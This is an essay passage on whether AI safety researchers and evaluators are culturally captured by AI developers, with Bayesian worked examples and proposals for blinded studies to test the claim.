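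Sceptics complain that no evidence could count against cultural capture. A critic can call a safety researcher captured if she agrees with Anthropic, and can explain any criticism she makes of Anthropic as harmless dissent that the company tolerates to look open-minded.

The complaint is fair when critics argue like this. Coglianese observes that people on the left see capture in weak rules and lax enforcement, while people on the right see it in strict rules that burden small firms. Yackee (2022) argues in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* that those who lose a policy dispute are more likely than the winners to call the process captured. The paper examines this idea with data from 41 US Food and Drug Administration regulations and guidance documents. If Yackee is right, an accusation of capture is partly evidence that the accuser didn't get what they wanted. People who want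 a pause in AI development have been losing that argument for years, so they should be particularly careful about alleging capture.

A resignation and the absence of one cannot both be evidence of capture. In the imaginary fields, a resignation happens in 60% of captured fields and 80% of honest ones, so there is no resignation in 40% of captured fields and 20% of honest ones. If the chance of capture starts at 50%, finding no resignation should raise it to about 67%, and finding one should lower it to about 43%. A critic may reply that captured and honest fields produce dissent equally often. That position is consistent, but it means that neither dissent nor silence is evidence about capture, so the critic has to stop citing researchers' silence.

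Defenders of safety researchers can make the same mistake in reverse. They may treat every criticism of a developer as proof of independence and every agreement as proof that the evidence was persuasive, which makes the claim of convergence as hard to refute as the claim of capture.

Cultural capture is a testable hypothesis. Kwak expects captured beliefs to be "sticky", because people who hold a view partly for identity or status are slow to give it up when presented with rational arguments. Researchers could test this by measuring how quickly evaluators revise a favourable verdict when strong new evidence contradicts it. If those with friends at the developer revise their verdicts as quickly as other evaluators, their beliefs aren't sticky in the way Kwak describes. Both sides should write down their predictions before anyone sees the results, so that an unwelcome answer is harder to explain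 away.

### Which results should change people's minds?

Someone who claims that a particular group of evaluators is captured should give up that claim if several good studies find no effect. The studies would have to show that the evaluators treat their friends' company and its rivals alike, whether or not they can see the names, and that unconnected experts who read the same confidential files reach similar conclusions. The studies would also have to be large enough to detect a modest bias, say five percentage points.

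One such result wouldn't be enough. In the example with hidden names, half of the captured fields show no vanishing gap, compared with 95% of the honest ones. A study that finds no vanishing gap therefore lowers the chance of capture only from 50% to about 34%. Three independent studies with the same result would lower it to about 13%, and a proponent who still believed in capture would then need other evidence.

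These results would clear the evaluators but not necessarily the developers. A company could still choose reviewers who had always agreed with it, and all of them might pass the test with hidden names. To check for this, researchers would compare the people a developer invited with equally qualified people it didn't invite.

The case for convergence would be weaker if evaluators accepted weaker evidence from a company where they had friends, but stopped doing so when the names were removed. It would also be weaker if outsiders with the same files were consistently harsher, or if employees' opinions moved towards the company's after they joined and moved back after they left. Money or access, rather than culture, could reasonably explain any of these results. That explanation would fail if the same leniency appeared among people who had friends at the developer but held no shares in it, wanted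 no job there and didn't need its permission to do their work.
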